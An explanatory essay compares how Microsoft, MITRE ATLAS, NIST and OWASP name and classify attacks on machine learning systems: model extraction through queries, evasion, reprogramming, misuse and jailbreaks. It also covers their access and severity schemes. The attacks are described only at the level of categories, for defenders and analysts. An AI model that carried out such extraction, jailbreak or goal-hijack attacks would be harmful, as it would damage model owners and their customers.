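| ATLAS, if the attacker wants the model itself | Extract AI Model | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Theft of intellectual property |
| ATLAS, if the attacker is preparing another attack | Train Proxy via Replication | Create Proxy AI Model | Preparation for evasion or other attacks |
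| NIST taxonomy | Model extraction | Privacy compromises | Loss of confidential information about the model |
| OWASP's machine learning list | Model theft | Its own entry | Loss of control over the model's parameters |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Model theft through use | Threats through use | Not the basis for grouping |

MITRE's two entries describe the same steps in almost the same words but differ in what the attacker does with the copy. The attacker might use it to avoid paying for each query or to design inputs that fool the original. The lender's logs would contain 1,150 queries in either case, so an analyst might have to guess which entry applies.

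OWASP's *ML05:2023 モデル盗用 (Model Theft)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, defines model theft as an attacker gaining access to the model's parameters, which fits the theft of a file better than copying through queries. Encryption and two-factor authentication, two of the recommended defences, would do little against a customer who sends permitted queries. Backups would help even less, because the lender still has its model. The most relevant suggestion is monitoring how customers use the model.

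OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI threats, groups attacks by where and how they take place, so model theft appears three times. An attacker can copy a model by querying it, obtain its parameters through a leak during development, or break into a live system to steal them. These methods call for different defences.

Mapping one scheme to another can introduce errors. *Model Extraction*, an entry in an online threat-modelling library, correctly describes the attack as systematic queries and recommends limiting their rate, but links it to the ATT&CK technique "Data from Cloud Storage Object". An analyst who followed that link to investigate a copied credit model would probably find nothing in the storage logs, because the attacker copied the model by querying it.

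Suppose four teams at a lender recorded the same attack. The security team might call it "Extract AI Model", the developers "model theft", the privacy office "privacy compromise", and an analyst using the online library "Data from Cloud Storage Object". If the lender merged these records by name, it would count four kinds of incident. If it grouped everything about stolen models together, it would mix this attack with break-ins where someone downloaded a model file. Either way, it could lose track of:

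- **The method.** Limits on queries can slow someone who is copying a model, while tighter file permissions can stop someone from downloading it.
- **The purpose.** If the attacker wants to prepare an evasion attack, the lender should look for loan applications designed to fool its model. A rival that only wants free credit ratings may never submit one.
- **The harm.** The label "privacy compromise" might start a search for customers whose data leaked, although copying a model need not expose anyone's data.
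- **The rules involved.** Lawyers need to know whether the attacker broke into a system, breached a contract or did neither.

The lender could avoid most of these problems by recording such facts separately and keeping each scheme's original identifier. Translating the names afterwards can't recover facts that nobody wrote down, and some translations are incomplete. For example, the AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source organisation for the finance industry, has a page called *OWASP ML Security Top 10* that links to four of the ten entries in OWASP's list, and model theft is not among them.

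Copying a language model is also called "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. In March 2026, MITRE added an entry on services that resell access to AI models. Attackers can use these services to spread queries over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes copying harder to detect than if one customer sent 1,150 queries. Vassilev and colleagues mention model extraction when discussing generative AI but leave it out of their index of attacks on generative AI systems. OWASP's language-model list no longer includes model theft. A company may therefore have more trouble classifying a copied chatbot than a copied credit model.

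### The access column

In the original paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues gave reasons for their answers on whether each attack violates access rules. They warned, for example, that existing law might not fit backdoors well, and that much could depend on the contract between the company that trains a model and the one that commissions it.

Microsoft's web version keeps the yes-or-no answers but omits these explanations and the questions about liability and US computer-crime law. Lawyers who read only the web version miss much of the material written for them. Microsoft still promises "commentary" on access in the introduction.

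The explanations also contain mistakes. In one attack, the attacker sends a corrupt image to exploit a software bug, and the paper describes them as a "trusted party" misusing their access. An outsider could send the same image, so the authors may have carried the phrase over from the entries above it. As a result, the "yes" answers cover both trusted suppliers who abuse their position and outsiders who exploit a bug.

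MISP's tag set is the clearest case of the column surviving, because it copied its answers. Other frameworks kept the distinction in a different form. MITRE separates "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", which uses a model's query interface, from "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", which uses ordinary intrusion. NIST's list of attacker capabilities makes a similar distinction. These categories show how an attacker reached a model, but not whether that access broke a rule.

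The column most likely did not spread because analysts and developers had more precise ways to describe access, and few of the later frameworks were written mainly for lawyers. It did not depend on Microsoft's internal procedures, and it is still relevant because it remains unclear which rule, if any, a paying customer breaks by copying a credit model.

### The bug bar

The bug bar depends much more on Microsoft's internal procedures. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it as part of the standard process that the company's security response centre and product teams use to handle reported flaws. It rates machine learning flaws alongside ordinary software flaws, for example as "critical" or "important", so a responder can decide whether to deal with a poisoning report or an ordinary bug first.

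Such ratings are hard to transfer to other organisations. Poisoning might worsen a photo app's captions or, as in the warfarin study, change a patient's dose. A company can allow for this when rating flaws in its own products, but a general catalogue can't. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendations on how much risk to accept because the answer is "highly contextual".

OWASP's machine learning list comes closest to an exception. Its entry on model theft scores the attack 4 for exploitability, 3 for detectability and 4 for technical impact, all labelled "moderate". The scores describe the attack in general rather than a flaw in a particular product. They also don't use Microsoft's ratings, so there is no good reason to think they came from the bug bar. The *Model Extraction* entry also rates its attack "medium", without explaining how the rating was chosen.

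Other bodies help readers set priorities without rating severity, for example through MITRE's maturity labels or the votes behind OWASP's language-model list. When OWASP (2026) announced its latest list, Michael Bargury of Zenity said that the experts' votes and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. They differed on misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh because of the incident data although experts had ranked it lower, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. A company cannot learn from votes or incident counts how badly a particular flaw could damage its product.

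Microsoft has continued to rate AI flaws by severity and published a new classification for them in August 2023. This continued use supports the view that others passed over the bug bar because it was tied to Microsoft's products and response process, rather than because it stopped working.

### The threat-modelling guide

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted engineers to browse the taxonomy, use the threat-modelling guide to plan countermeasures, and then consult the bug bar. There is little sign that MITRE, NIST or OWASP adopted the guide's questions. Any use by development teams would be hard to detect, because companies rarely publish their security reviews.

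The guide also competed with methods that ENISA and Britain's NCSC designed for examining a system, and with STRIDE, Microsoft's 1999 checklist, which many developers already knew. The *Model Extraction* entry classifies copying a model as "Information Disclosure", one of STRIDE's six categories. The label is less specific than a question about who can query the model and how often, but it applies to any kind of software. STRIDE has probably spread further than the 2019 questions partly for this reason.

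The guide's limited visible influence is more likely due to established methods of threat modelling than to its internal use at Microsoft. Internal use explains less here than it does for the bug bar, because Microsoft also published the guide for outsiders, and questions about a system's training data or interfaces do not depend on Microsoft's response process.

### "Perturbation attack"

"Evasion" was already a common academic name in 2017, so MITRE and NIST had an established alternative to Microsoft's heading. OWASP's volunteers used neither name and chose "input manipulation", possibly because developers could understand it without knowing the academic literature.

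"Perturbation" is also an awkward name for a type of attack because it describes a change rather than the attacker's goal. Siva Kumar and colleagues use the same word to describe common corruption, one of their accidental failures. The *Model Extraction* entry recommends "output perturbation" as a defence to prevent an exact copy. The category has fallen out of use, but Vassilev and colleagues still write that attackers add perturbations to inputs.

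MITRE's "Evade AI Model" is broader than Microsoft's category in one respect, because it includes deepfakes that fool a system expecting a real face or voice. An attacker can generate a deepfake without altering an existing input. MITRE also has a separate technique, "Craft Adversarial Data", for preparing a misleading input, while Microsoft's heading covered both preparing and using one.

"Evasion" also has a weakness as a name, because it does not fit every attack it covers. One example in the 2019 taxonomy is a recording altered so that it sounds almost unchanged to a person, but a model transcribes it as completely different text. The attacker in that example is not hiding from a detector, so Microsoft's term arguably describes the attack better. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than accuracy in the choice of name.

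### Reprogramming and misuse

In the experiment behind Microsoft's reprogramming category, researchers made an image classifier count squares. They also imagined an attacker who sends captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, to a photo service's classifier and uses the answers to create spam accounts. The attacker would be making the model perform an unapproved task and using someone else's computers for free.

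Later frameworks treat these two benefits separately. NIST's "misuse" and OWASP's "agent goal hijack" are the closest categories for the unapproved task. For the computing power, MITRE distinguishes resource hijacking, in which attackers use a victim's AI resources for their own purposes, from cost harvesting, in which they try to run up the victim's bill.

Misuse has largely replaced reprogramming as a concern, but the two ideas differ. An image classifier has one job, so making it count squares is outside its purpose. A chatbot can translate, write code or solve puzzles, and an unexpected task is a problem only if someone has forbidden it. Reprogramming therefore became less relevant as models became more general. It was also never very prominent, and got no votes in Microsoft's 2020 survey.

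The newer names are not fully consistent either. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack through prompts, and they call retraining a model to remove its refusals "fine-tuning circumvention". MITRE's "LLM Jailbreak" covers both prompts and changes to the model's parameters. Two companies could therefore both report a jailbreak when one attacker had written a prompt and the other had altered the model.

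### Microsoft's current terms

Microsoft's web version of the 2019 taxonomy still uses the terms "perturbation attack", "model stealing" and "reprogramming", and still refers readers to the threat-modelling guide and the bug bar. This doesn't show that Microsoft's staff still prefer the old terms.

*Data exfiltration*, apparently a copy of a Microsoft training module, refers readers to ATLAS. It uses "model exfiltration" and "model theft" as general terms, and "API-based extraction" for copying a model through queries. It distinguishes copying through queries from taking a model's files, but puts both under data exfiltration, the confusion that Siva Kumar and colleagues had tried to clear up in 2019.
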